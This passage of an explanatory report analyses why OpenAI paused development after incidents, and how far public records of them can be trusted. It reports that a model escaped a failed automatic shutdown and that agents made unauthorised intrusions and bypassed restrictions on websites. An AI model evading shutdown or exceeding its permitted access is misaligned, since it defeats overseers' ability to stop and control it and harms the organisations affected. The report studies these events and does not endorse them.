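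The failed shutdown gave OpenAI another reason for a broad pause. After the July intrusion, it could identify and stop the kinds of job most likely to cause another intrusion. In September, only one model had escaped, but any job that relied on the same automatic stop might have been just as hard to halt. A fault in a single agent usually justifies restricting that agent, whereas a fault in a shared safeguard justifies restricting everything that depends on it. With GPT-4o, the fault was in one version, so OpenAI could replace it with the previous version, which still worked.

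Publicity is harder to rule out. The Insider reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on AI companies in a letter to halt development about a week before OpenAI's August announcement. If the two-week pause had ended by then, it began before his letter. In September, OpenAI announced the pause just after making embarrassing disclosures, so the public reaction could have affected the decision to pause or only the timing of the announcement.

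As far as the public record shows, no regulator ordered any of these pauses. Governments seem to have had more influence on outside scrutiny than on the pauses. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess its models and safeguards, partly to support its commitments under a White House accord. California has also sued the company. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

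### What public accounts leave out

Many incidents became public in September partly because companies had started looking for them. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some cases were months old. According to TechSpot, an agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian health statistics website in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. Also in September, Google disclosed intrusions from May after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*. The rise in reports is therefore not evidence that models were getting worse.

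Incidents that companies never noticed, or dealt with quietly, are missing from the record. So are most decisions to carry on, because a company rarely needs to explain why it did nothing. OpenAI's November document may make the record more complete. The company now investigates safeguard failures whether or not they caused harm, and any employee can propose an incident for publication. OpenAI still controls what is published, because its own Safety Advisory Group decides when staff disagree.

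Companies also wrote most of the detailed accounts, and they have an interest in describing their pauses as prompt and costly. California, by contrast, accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Under the new agreements, Apollo Research will have access to flagged behaviour and intervention records for selected models. Those records could show how often OpenAI's staff did not intervene after an alert, which would reveal more about their threshold than a few public pauses can.

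Nobody can observe what would have happened without a pause. OpenAI's agents found real flaws in September, but the company might have found them while training continued, and the models in training might never have exploited them. A period without escapes afterwards would be weak evidence that the repairs had worked. If escapes happened once every three months on average, two months would pass without one about half the time even if the repairs had no effect.
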